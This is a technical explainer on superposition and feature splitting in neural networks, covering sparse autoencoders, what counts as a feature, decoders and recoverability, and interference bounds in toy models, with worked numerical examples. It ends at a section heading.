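# Superposition and feature splitting in neural networks: definitions, measurement, and the subspace description

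## What activations, features and sparse autoencoders are

Superposition and feature splitting are terms from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does from the numbers inside it. Superposition is the hypothesis that the network itself represents more features (properties of its input) than it has dimensions, by giving those features overlapping directions. Feature splitting is a pattern researchers observe in the sparse autoencoders they fit to the network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the first one's internal numbers into parts, and feature splitting occurs when a larger autoencoder has several narrow units where a smaller one had a single broad unit.

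### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A neural network turns input into output in stages called layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers called the activation, h. An activation with m numbers is a vector, which can be pictured as a point in m-dimensional space or as an arrow from the origin to that point. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a separate activation for every token at every layer. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, an open language model, has 36 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A paragraph of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,600 activations.

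Qwen3-8B is a transformer, like most current language models. The residual stream is the vector that runs through a transformer from bottom to top. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a running sum. It starts as an embedding of the token. Each layer then reads the stream and adds to it the output of an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and the output of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Apart from some rescaling, the stream at any layer equals the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added.

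The MLP multiplies h by a matrix to get a second, usually much longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, and multiplies the result by another matrix to get back to m numbers. Each entry of the long list is a neuron. In the original transformer, the nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Many newer models use gated versions of the same block.

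The entries of the residual stream do not count as neurons, because nothing is special about its axes. If we rotate every vector in a residual stream or a word embedding, and adjust the weights that write to it and read from it to compensate, the model computes exactly what it did before. Applying ReLU, however, gives a result that depends on the axes. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls axes that matter in this way a privileged basis and keeps the word "neuron" for them. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with single neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

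### Features as directions

The usual starting assumption about how activations carry information is the linear representation hypothesis. Under it, an activation is approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each feature:

$$h \approx x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots + x_n w_n$$

Here n is the number of features, w_i is the direction of feature i, and x_i is its value on this input, which is zero when the feature is absent. Only the step that combines these values and directions has to be linear, so x_i itself may be a very complicated function of the text, as it presumably is for a feature like "this passage is sarcastic".

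Elhage and colleagues give a decent argument for expecting networks to represent features as directions. A typical layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input, so a neuron in the next layer can pick up a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction, but not if it has a more complicated form. There is also experimental evidence. Linear probes, which are simple detectors that read a property off a single direction, succeed across many models and concepts, and adding a direction to an activation can change what a model does. Barez and colleagues take such results to support a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts have linear representations. The strong version, that all concepts do, faces a good number of counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds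 in some settings.

A feature direction need not be a neuron. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, make the point with two features and a 45-degree rotation, and it is easy to put numbers to it. Take a layer with two neurons, and let the feature directions be

$$w_1 = (0.71,\ 0.71), \qquad w_2 = (-0.71,\ 0.71).$$

If feature 1 has value 2 and feature 2 has value 1, the activation is about (0.71, 2.12). Neither neuron's value matches a feature's value, because each neuron responds to both features. Neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things are called polysemantic. Both feature values can still be recovered exactly because the two directions are at right angles. Multiplying the activation entry by entry with w_1 and adding the results gives 2, and doing the same with w_2 gives 1. The neurons are mixed here only because the features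 sit at an angle to the axes, and there are no more features than dimensions.

### What counts as a feature

All this takes for granted that we know what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and had doubts about each.

*Toy Models of Superposition* discusses three definitions of a feature. The first counts any function of the input, which the paper considers too broad because "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" is not. The second requires a feature to be a concept that humans can understand. This is too narrow, because if AlphaFold, the protein-folding model, relies on a chemical structure that no chemist has noticed, that structure should still count. The third, which the paper uses, defines a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The paper acknowledges that this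 definition is slightly circular and presents it without strong commitment to it.

The definition of a feature determines n, the number of features, and superposition is the claim that n exceeds the number of dimensions. If any function counts as a feature, superposition is trivially true, because a two-dimensional activation that stores "cat" and "car" also stores their sum, their difference and every other mixture, which makes infinitely many features. If only concepts humans can understand count, n depends partly on us. If the test is what a much larger network would do, n depends on a network that perhaps nobody has trained. So a claim that a layer holds more features than dimensions is incomplete without a definition of "feature".

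Later work has not settled on a definition of a feature. Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts a concept and causally matters to its expression. This adds a causal test, in which intervening on the structure should change behaviour connected with the concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, linear directions and circuit components among the things researchers call features, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

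Researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a direction, and for the thing in the world that it represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows terms for these two, calling the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. "How many features does this layer have?" could therefore be a question about directions or about concepts, and the two counts may differ.

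### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to estimate a trained network's feature directions from its activations alone. They run the network over a large body of text, record the activations at one place in it, and train a second network, the SAE, to rebuild each activation from a few learned directions. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used 8 billion activations from the MLP of a small transformer.

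The units of this second network are its latents. The encoder computes a number for each latent j by taking a weighted sum of the entries of h, with weights e_j, and adding a bias b_j. ReLU then sets the negative results to zero. What remains is the latent's activation, z_j, and the latent is active if z_j is above zero. The decoder goes the other way. Each latent has a decoder direction d_j, a vector as long as h, and the decoder scales each direction by its latent's activation and adds them all up, together with one overall bias b:

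$$z_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_j \cdot h + b_j), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

The set of decoder directions is called the dictionary, and the number of directions is its width. The number of latents active on a given input is called L0, which authors usually report as an average over many inputs.

In a toy example with m = 3 and a dictionary of width 4, the encoder weights equal the decoder directions, every latent has a bias of −0.1, and the decoder's bias is zero. The activation to reconstruct is h = (2, 0.6, 0.8).

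| Latent | Decoder direction | Weighted sum plus bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | −0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.82 | 0 |

Two latents are active, so L0 is 2. The decoder adds 1.9 times the first direction to 0.9 times the second and gets (1.9, 0.54, 0.72), which is close to h but slightly shorter.

It falls short because of the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. The standard loss has two terms:

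$$\text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The first is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the L1 sparsity penalty, the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher picks. In the example, the error is 0.02 and the latent activations sum to 2.8, so with λ = 0.2 the loss is 0.58. A perfect copy would need latent activations of 2 and 1, giving a loss of 0.60, so the slightly inaccurate copy has the lower loss. Barez and colleagues call this the shrinkage effect. Because of it, a latent's activation can underestimate how strongly something is present.

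L1 is easier to train with than L0, although L0 more directly measures the goal, a small number of active latents. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, which almost never change a whole-number count, so L0 gives no information about which way to adjust them. L1 does, but without a further constraint the autoencoder could halve every z_j and double the length of every d_j, lowering the penalty without reducing the number of active latents. Researchers therefore usually hold the decoder directions at length 1.

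Newer designs control L0 more directly. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest latent activations for each input and zeroes the rest. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each latent and zeroes activations below it. Its training loss includes L0 itself, using an approximate gradient. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides JumpReLU autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, with widths from about 16,000 to a million and L0 targets between 10 and 150. The Qwen Team trained TopK autoencoders for Qwen3-8B with a width of 64K, 16 times the length of the activation, and k set to 50 or 100. Bricken and colleagues covered a wider relative range, from 512 to 131,072 latents for 512 neurons.

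An SAE is a fairly weak tool for finding sparse decompositions, partly by design. Finding the sparsest exact way to write a vector as a sum of given directions is computationally intractable. Bricken and colleagues worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot access. An encoder that does one matrix multiplication and a ReLU is roughly as powerful as an MLP layer.

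### Why a latent is not yet a feature

Many papers also call the units of an autoencoder "features". In *'Feature' is overloaded terminology*, Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind objects that this can beg the question, since whether a network represents some property is separate from whether a particular autoencoder has found that representation. Smith proposes keeping "feature" for the property and the network's representation of it, and calling the autoencoder's unit a "latent". McDougall and colleagues use the terms the same way.

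The distinction is needed because the loss has terms only for reconstruction accuracy and sparsity, not for what a latent means or whether the network uses it. A person or another model interprets the latent after training, by looking at the inputs on which it is most active and writing a label.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give an example of how this can lead to feature splitting. A network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of width 6 can have one latent for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two latents. A dictionary of width 9 can have one latent for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Suppose that "blue" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles, each present with value 1. The smaller dictionary's two activations sum to 2, while the larger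 dictionary has a single direction halfway between them, with an activation of 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the blue square exactly, but the larger one has a lower L1 penalty. Someone using the larger dictionary would report that the "blue" latent has split into "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle".

Williams and colleagues would not necessarily call that a fault in either dictionary, because they doubt that a network has one true decomposition. But the network is the same in both cases. Even if it kept its six features in six dimensions, all at right angles and with no superposition, the latent would still split.

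## Deciding what counts as superposition

Whether a latent splits depends partly on the autoencoder, but whether a network uses superposition should depend only on the network, so we need a test that does not mention autoencoders. Elhage and colleagues offer the loose test that superposition "simply means that there are more features than dimensions", but a representation can meet it and still be useless.

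Suppose two features in a one-dimensional layer both have the direction +1. The activation is then h = x_1 + x_2, where each x_i is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The layer has two features in one dimension, but when h is 1, the activation doesn't show which of the two is present.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, proposed a stricter definition, which Shi and colleagues adopt in their survey. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

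1. Interference: the direction of every feature in the set has a nonzero dot product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set.
2. Recoverability: one decoder recovers every feature in the set from h, to within a stated tolerance ε.

"Decoder" here means any rule for getting the feature values back from h. In a sparse autoencoder that job belongs, confusingly, to the encoder. The score for each feature is

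$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } (x_i - \hat x_i)^2}{\text{variance of } x_i}$$

where x̂_i is the value the decoder returns. Perfect recovery gives 1, and always guessing the feature's average value gives 0. A feature passes if its R² is at least 1 − ε.

When h = 1, the best guess for each of the two features that share the direction +1 is 1/2. If the features are independent and equally common, this gives an R² of exactly 1/2. No decoder can do better, so the pair is not in superposition at any tolerance below 1/2.

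### Overlapping directions and mixed neurons

Neither condition involves neurons. The earlier example of a 45-degree rotation shows why. Both neurons respond to both features, but the dot product of the feature directions is still zero, because rotating the whole space doesn't change dot products. This is therefore not superposition, even though the neurons look polysemantic.

Polysemantic neurons can also appear in models with at least as many dimensions as features, according to work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) that Shi and colleagues cite. Random initialisation can place several features on the same neuron, and training that rewards sparsity can keep them there. A test based on neurons also couldn't be applied to the residual stream, which has no neurons.

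Overlap by itself is a fairly weak property, though. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, describe two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions are not at right angles but which linear probes read perfectly. To put numbers on it, let

$$w_{\text{cat}} = (1,\ 0), \qquad w_{\text{happy}} = (0.6,\ 0.8).$$

Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). A probe along the "cat" direction gives 1 for "cat" but also 0.6 for "happy". The probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the probe (0, 1.25) does the reverse. A feature's direction therefore has to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' probes, but it need not be orthogonal to their directions.

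"Cat" and "happy" meet both of Prieto and colleagues' conditions, even though they are only two features in two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that any invertible linear map of a word embedding, not only a rotation, leaves the model's output unchanged if the later weights compensate. One such map sends "cat" to (1, 0) and "happy" to (0, 1), which removes the overlap. So when there are no more features than dimensions and their directions are linearly independent, the interference condition can depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. With more features than dimensions, at least one pair must overlap in any coordinates, because at most m nonzero directions can be at right angles to one another in m dimensions. A particular feature may still overlap none of the others. The count in the loose definition is therefore still worth giving alongside the two conditions.

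### Two features in one dimension

Two features can share one dimension much more successfully if they point in opposite directions. This is the worked example in the survey by Shi and colleagues. Let w_1 = 1 and w_2 = −1, so that

$$h = x_1 - x_2.$$

Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. The decoder returns ReLU(h) for feature 1 and ReLU(−h) for feature 2. With p = 0.05:

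| Features present | Probability | h | Decoder returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9025 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Feature 1 only | 0.0475 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Feature 2 only | 0.0475 | −1 | (0, 1) |
| Both | 0.0025 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The decoder is wrong only when both features are present. That happens with probability p², and the squared error for each feature is then 1, so the average squared error is p². The variance of a feature that equals 1 with probability p is p(1 − p). Hence

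$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is 0.947 for p = 0.05. It approaches 1 as the features get rarer, and falls to 0.57 at p = 0.3.

A linear decoder predicts x_1 with a straight line, ah + c. The best slope is the covariance of x_1 and h divided by the variance of h, which is p(1 − p) over 2p(1 − p), or 1/2. The best line is therefore h/2 + p, which for p = 0.05 gives 0.05 when h is 0, 0.55 when h is 1, and −0.45 when h is −1. No straight line can match the correct answer, which is flat to the left of zero and rises to the right of it. R² is 1/2 for every p. Making the features rarer does not help, because the line is badly wrong even when only one feature is present.

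A failed linear probe does not show that a feature is absent or poorly represented in a layer. For example, a linear probe for feature 1 might get an R² of 0.5 even though one ReLU recovers nearly all of the feature.

Prieto and colleagues call the two cases linear and nonlinear superposition. A feature is in linear superposition if some linear decoder recovers it to the stated tolerance, as with "cat" and "happy". It is in nonlinear superposition if some decoder recovers it but no linear decoder does, as with the opposed pair at a tolerance of, say, 0.1.

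They found both linear and nonlinear superposition in small autoencoders with a ReLU output. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia text, so each word is a known feature. With 1,000 dimensions, a linear decoder recovered the names of the months with an R² of 0.98, though no two of their directions were orthogonal. Overlap can even help when words tend to occur together. For example, "December" in a passage adds to the reading for "Christmas", which is often in the passage too. With 800 dimensions and a recovery threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in nonlinear superposition, so linear probes would have missed almost nine-tenths of these words.

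### Which decoders to allow

Shi and colleagues distinguish four families of decoder:

- linear maps, with a constant added;
- linear maps followed by a fixed nonlinear function on each output, such as the ReLU decoder above or the encoder of a ReLU autoencoder;
- sparse optimisation, which searches for a sparse set of feature values that could have produced h;
- any function at all.

The decoder family affects how wide a layer has to be. Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions m are enough to recover n features when at most k are active at once. Sparse optimisation can do this with m of order k log(n/k), which is a classical result. For a single linear decoder, they proved that m of order k² log n is enough, and that m must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(n/k). In both cases n can grow exponentially with m, but doubling the number of simultaneously active features roughly doubles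 the width needed for sparse optimisation and roughly quadruples it for a linear decoder.

Garg and colleagues also proved that adding a bias and a nonlinear function to a linear probe does not greatly increase the number of features a layer can store. This is consistent with the one-dimensional example, where a ReLU raised R² from 0.5 to 0.947, because the two results use different error criteria. They require small error on every combination of up to k active features. In the one-dimensional example, having both features active gives the same h as having neither active, so no decoder can meet that requirement. The ReLU decoder scores well only because R² is an average and the two features are rarely active together.

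Linear decoders also look better under a gentler criterion. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, supposes that the feature directions are random and asks the decoder to succeed with high probability on any one given set of active features. Without noise, and with feature values no larger than 1 in size, it is enough to have

$$m \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{2n}{\delta},$$

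where ε is now the largest error allowed on any feature and δ is the probability of failure. For 100,000 features with 20 active at a time, an error of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1%, this comes to about 2,700 dimensions. The requirement grows in proportion to k and not k². A trained network need not have random directions, so the formula shows what is possible for a layer of that width and not what any particular layer does.

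The right family of decoders depends on the question. A linear map followed by a nonlinearity is the natural choice for studying what the next MLP can pick up in a single step. But a transformer has many layers, and Vompa argues that it could decode features iteratively and so pack them more densely than a standard sparse autoencoder can read. The argument rests on a proof that transformers can implement such algorithms, but the proof does not establish whether trained language models do so.

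### Measuring the amount of superposition

Shi and colleagues introduce two measures. One, the packing degree, is the largest number of features that meet both conditions with a single decoder from the chosen family, divided by m. A value above 1 means the layer has more readable features than dimensions. In the one-dimensional example with p = 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.1, the packing degree is 2 if we allow the ReLU decoder, but 0 if we allow only linear decoders, because then no set of features meets both conditions. A layer whose features are all orthogonal also gets 0, because none of them overlap, so the packing degree is not a general count of a layer's features.

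We can use the word counts from Prieto and colleagues to estimate the packing degree, or number of features per dimension, of their 800-dimensional autoencoder. Counting all 4,595 words in superposition gives about 5.7, while counting only the 522 words that a linear decoder can recover gives about 0.65. Whether the layer has more than one feature per dimension therefore depends on the decoder.

The second measure, the superposition benefit, is how much overlap reduces the error. It takes the total squared error of the best representation of the same width without overlap, and subtracts the total squared error of the actual representation, using the best decoder in the family each time:

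$$S = \min_{\text{no overlap}} \text{error} \; - \; \text{error of the actual representation}$$

In one dimension, the only way to avoid overlap is to drop a feature. The best guess for the dropped feature is its average, p, which gives an error of p(1 − p), or 0.0475. The opposed pair with its ReLU decoder has an error of 2p², or 0.005, so the benefit is about 0.0425 if we allow any decoder. If we allow only linear decoders, each feature in the pair keeps half its variance as error, so the total is again 0.0475 and the benefit is exactly zero.

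### Six levels of claim

Both measures require the feature directions. A toy model's weights contain them, but researchers have to estimate them in a language model. Most results about real networks therefore support some other claim about a feature, and Shi and colleagues sort these claims into six levels.

| Level | What the claim says |
|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature from h better than a stated predictor that does not use h |
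| 2. Accessibility | A decoder from a stated family recovers the feature to a stated tolerance |
| 3. Identification | A method recovers the direction itself from samples of h, up to sign and scale |
| 4. Functional substitution | Replacing h with its reconstruction preserves the network's behaviour |
| 5. Causal deployment | Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
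| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts counterfactuals outside the data used to fit it |

A higher level does not always imply the lower ones. A reconstruction can preserve behaviour, for example, without recovering the true directions.

Chess-playing networks illustrate representation and accessibility. Karvonen and colleagues (2024), as reported by Shi and colleagues, trained a transformer on chess transcripts and tested whether its activations contain the state of the board. Linear probes reached a classification score (not R²) of 0.98, which is good evidence of accessibility. But a probe for castling rights also reached 0.89 on a network with random weights. Castling rights are correlated with the move number and the syntax of the transcript, so even an untrained network carries statistical information about them. This is enough to count as representation, but it doesn't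 show what training achieved.

Testing identification requires knowing the true directions in advance. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and counted a direction as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it. With features that fire at a constant rate, TopK autoencoders recovered 99.9% of the directions. BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions but still explained about two-thirds of the variance. Decent reconstruction is therefore weak evidence of identification, and nobody can run this check on a language model whose directions are unknown.

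Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give an example of functional substitution. They replaced a language model's MLPs with sparse substitutes called transcoders. On a fixed prompt, the resulting model reproduces the original's output exactly because they add the transcoders' errors back in as separate terms. In their 18-layer model, 39% of the weighted influence from input to output passed through those error terms, so the substitute leaves a good deal of the original's behaviour unexplained.

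For causal deployment, Shi and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues (2025), who studied how some language models arrange days of the week and months in circles. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, patching only the plane that contains the circle reproduced most of the effect of patching the whole layer. GPT-2 small also has clean circles, but the claim about them is weaker without a causal test.

The survey does not credit any result with mechanistic faithfulness. The closest is probably from Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), who trained 50 neurons in a toy network to compute a function of 100 features and worked out which neurons encode each feature. They then transplanted one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, and the largest output moved to the second feature in every pair they tested. Results on language models are much weaker. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*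 of May 2026, a language model had to identify which of three to five similar latents would steer a prompt. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 when given the latents' top-activating examples, and 0.355 when also given their effects on the output and their downstream connections.

A claim of superposition requires evidence that a whole set of features is accessible at once, and estimates of their directions good enough to show that they overlap. None of the six levels is such a claim. For example, steering along a direction can show that the direction affects behaviour, but not whether other directions overlap it.

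### What a claim has to state

Anyone who says that a layer has superposition should first list the features and explain why they count as separate. The two-part definition does not specify which features to count, and it does not rule out the trivial case of "cat", "car" and "cat plus car". If "cat" and "car" have values x_1 and x_2, and the three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activation is (2x_1 + x_2, x_1 + 2x_2). A linear decoder can recover all three values exactly from this activation. Each direction overlaps another, so the packing degree is 1.5, even though the third feature adds no information.

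The input distribution matters just as much. In the one-dimensional example, with the weights held fixed, the ReLU decoder gets an R² of 0.947 when the two features are independent and each has a 5% chance of appearing. It recovers both features exactly if they never appear together. If they always appear together, h is always zero and no decoder does better than guessing the average.

A claim about superposition must also specify a class of decoders. One working decoder from that class is enough to show that a set of features is recoverable, but showing that the set is not recoverable requires an argument that covers every decoder in the class. A failed attempt at recovery is therefore not enough.

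Finally, the claimant should state the tolerance and whether it applies to the average error or to the worst case. With p = 0.05, the opposed pair is in superposition at a tolerance of 0.1 but not at 0.05, because the best possible decoder reaches an R² of just under 0.948. Shi and colleagues found no packing degree reported with these choices for the trained networks they surveyed.

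## Calculating interference when the features are known

In a toy model, the researcher chooses the features and can read their directions off the weights, and so can calculate exactly how much the features interfere.

### The ReLU toy model

Elhage and colleagues built such a model to find out whether ordinary training produces superposition. Its input is a list x of n feature values. Each x_i is nonzero with probability p, in which case it is a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W with m rows and n columns compresses the list into an activation, and the columns of W are the feature directions w_i. The same matrix, transposed, reads the values back, and a bias and a ReLU follow:

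$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance I_i that sets how much a mistake on feature i costs:

$$\text{loss} = \text{average of } \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - \hat x_i)^2$$

For comparison, they also trained a linear model, which is the same thing without the ReLU.

One experiment had 20 features in 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear model gave the five most important features a dimension each and dropped the other fifteen. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always present. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, at first as pairs pointing in opposite directions. The less important features shared dimensions first, and the most important ones did so only when the features were very rare.

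### Signal and cross-talk

Before the bias and the ReLU, the readout for feature i is

$$w_i \cdot h = \underbrace{\lVert w_i\rVert^2 x_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j}_{\text{cross-talk}}$$

Shi and colleagues write the same split for a readout with its own directions v_i, where the relevant overlaps are v_i · w_j.

For the linear model, suppose that the features are independent with variance 1, and that the bias takes care of their averages. The loss is then

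$$\sum_i I_i \Big[ (1 - \lVert w_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{j\neq i} (w_i\cdot w_j)^2 \Big]$$

The first term, which Elhage and colleagues call the feature benefit, rewards the model for giving feature i a direction of about length 1. The second term is the interference. If two equally important features share one dimension, dropping one gives a loss of 1. Storing them as +1 and −1 removes that loss but adds 1 of interference to each readout, for a total of 2. Shrinking the two directions to +0.71 and −0.71 lowers the total to 1, which is no better than dropping a feature.

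For any n and m, no linear model of independent features has a lower loss than one that drops the n − m least important features. The matrix WᵀW has rank at most m, so the loss is at least the sum of the n − m smallest importances, and dropping those features achieves exactly this minimum. A linear model that overlaps features can at best match it.

The ReLU changes this because it treats positive and negative cross-talk differently. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate three features in a plane with colours. Red, green and blue get directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other, so each pair has a dot product of −1/2. With no bias, the model handles some colours as follows:

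| Input (red, green, blue) | Readout before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Red (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Yellow (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| White (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Black (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is active, interference affects only features whose correct value is zero. It makes their readings negative, the ReLU sets them to zero, and the output is exact. When two features are active, each lowers the other's reading, so yellow comes out at half strength. White produces the same activation as black, so no decoder could tell them apart.

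Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often several features are active together. When p is small enough that nearly every input has at most one active feature, most of the loss comes from inputs with a single active feature, and training favours arrangements with mostly negative overlaps. A negative bias pushes the interference from small positive overlaps below zero, but it also shrinks the reading of the active feature.

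### The phase change

Elhage and colleagues trained models with two features and one dimension to find when sharing the dimension gives a lower loss than using it for only one feature. They fixed the importance of the first feature at 1, varied the importance I of the second from 0.1 to 10, and varied p from 1 down to 0.01. For each combination they trained ten models, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. They compared the results with the calculated losses of three obvious solutions: keeping only the first feature, keeping only the second, and storing the two in opposite directions.

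The calculation is short if the biases are zero. A random number between 0 and 1 has an average square of 1/3, so dropping the second feature costs Ip/3. As before, the opposed pair makes mistakes only when both features are present, with probability p². Each readout is then wrong by the smaller of the two values, whose average square is 1/6, so the cost is (1 + I)p²/6. The opposed pair is cheaper than dropping the second feature when

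$$p < \frac{2I}{1+I}$$

When the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the threshold is p = 0.18. The two loss curves cross there at different slopes, so the best weights jump from one solution to the other. Elhage and colleagues call this jump a phase change, and it also appeared in the trained models.

In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath calculated the expected loss of the bias-free model exactly and found another solution at high p, beyond the three obvious ones, in which both features have a weight near +0.71. Each output is the average of the two values. With equal importances, the expected loss is p/3 − p²/4, which is lower than the opposed pair's p²/3 when p exceeds 4/7. At p = 0.8, the losses are 0.107 and 0.213. The two features share one direction, like the earlier pair that failed the recoverability condition, so this is a merger and not superposition.

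Rarity also affects whether features share dimensions in other toy models. Scherlis and colleagues (2022), whose results Shi and colleagues summarise, studied a model with a quadratic output and centred, independent features. Features in this model can share dimensions at the optimum only if their kurtosis (the average fourth power divided by the square of the average square) is above 3, the value for a Gaussian. A Gaussian feature that is switched off 95% of the time has a kurtosis of 60. Even above the threshold, only features of middling importance share dimensions. The most important features get a dimension each, and the least important get none.

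### The least possible overlap

Some of the interference is unavoidable, and the amount follows from n and m alone if every direction has length 1. Put all the dot products w_i · w_j into an n-by-n table, G = WᵀW. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues of G add up to n. None of them is negative, and at most m are nonzero because the directions live in m dimensions. The sum of their squares is smallest when m of them equal n/m, which gives n²/m. But the sum of the squared eigenvalues is also the sum of all the squared entries of G, and the diagonal contributes n of that. What remains is the total squared overlap:

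$$\sum_{i\neq j} (w_i\cdot w_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{n^2}{m} - n \;=\; \frac{n(n-m)}{m}$$

The sum counts each pair twice. Directions that reach the minimum form a tight frame, which roughly means that they cover all m dimensions evenly.

The table has n(n − 1) entries off the diagonal, and the largest squared entry must be at least the average one. This gives the Welch bound on the worst pair:

$$\max_{i\neq j} |w_i\cdot w_j| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}$$

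The three colours reach it exactly, since n = 3 and m = 2 give 1/2.

The bound is tiny in a wide layer. Suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions held 100,000 features. The largest overlap between two features would have to be at least about 0.015, which corresponds to an angle of 89 degrees. But each feature's squared overlaps with all the others would add up to at least 23 on average, so if every feature were active at once with independent values, the cross-talk would be much larger than the signal. If only 20 features were active, each with a value of 1, and the overlaps had random signs, the typical cross-talk would be about 0.07.

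### The pentagon

When five unit directions in a plane are spaced 72 degrees apart, each has two near neighbours, with a dot product of 0.309, and two far ones, with a dot product of −0.809. The squares are 0.095 and 0.655, so the squared overlaps of each direction with the other four sum to 1.5, and the total for all five is 7.5. The lower bound on this total is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5, so no other five unit directions in a plane have a smaller total. The largest overlap in absolute value, 0.809, is well above the Welch bound of 0.612 because the overlaps in a tight frame can be unequal.

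Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of a feature as the share of a dimension that it gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat w_i\cdot w_j)^2}$$

Here ŵ_i is w_i scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has D_i = 1, and a dropped feature has D_i = 0. In the pentagon, each feature has D_i = 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5. Scherlis and colleagues proved that the dimensionalities can never add up to more than m. The pentagon reaches this limit, since m = 2 and 5 × 2/5 = 2.

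For independent features with variance 1, a linear readout of the pentagon along its own directions gives an expected squared error of 7.5, while dropping three of the features gives only 3. Shi and colleagues point out that a linear readout with different directions could lower the pentagon's error, but only to n − m, which is also 3.

With a ReLU and one active feature, the two overlaps of −0.809 cause no error, because the ReLU sets negative outputs to zero. This removes 1.31 of the 1.5 in interference and leaves 0.19. If the features only take the values 0 and 1, the model can remove the rest by scaling the squared length of every direction up to 1.447 and setting every bias to −0.447. The output is then 1.447 − 0.447 = 1 for the active feature and 0.309 × 1.447 − 0.447 = 0 for its near neighbours. The model therefore recovers all five features exactly from two dimensions, provided that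 only one is active at a time. When the values vary between 0 and 1, no fixed bias is right for all of them, and some error remains.

### The shapes that training finds

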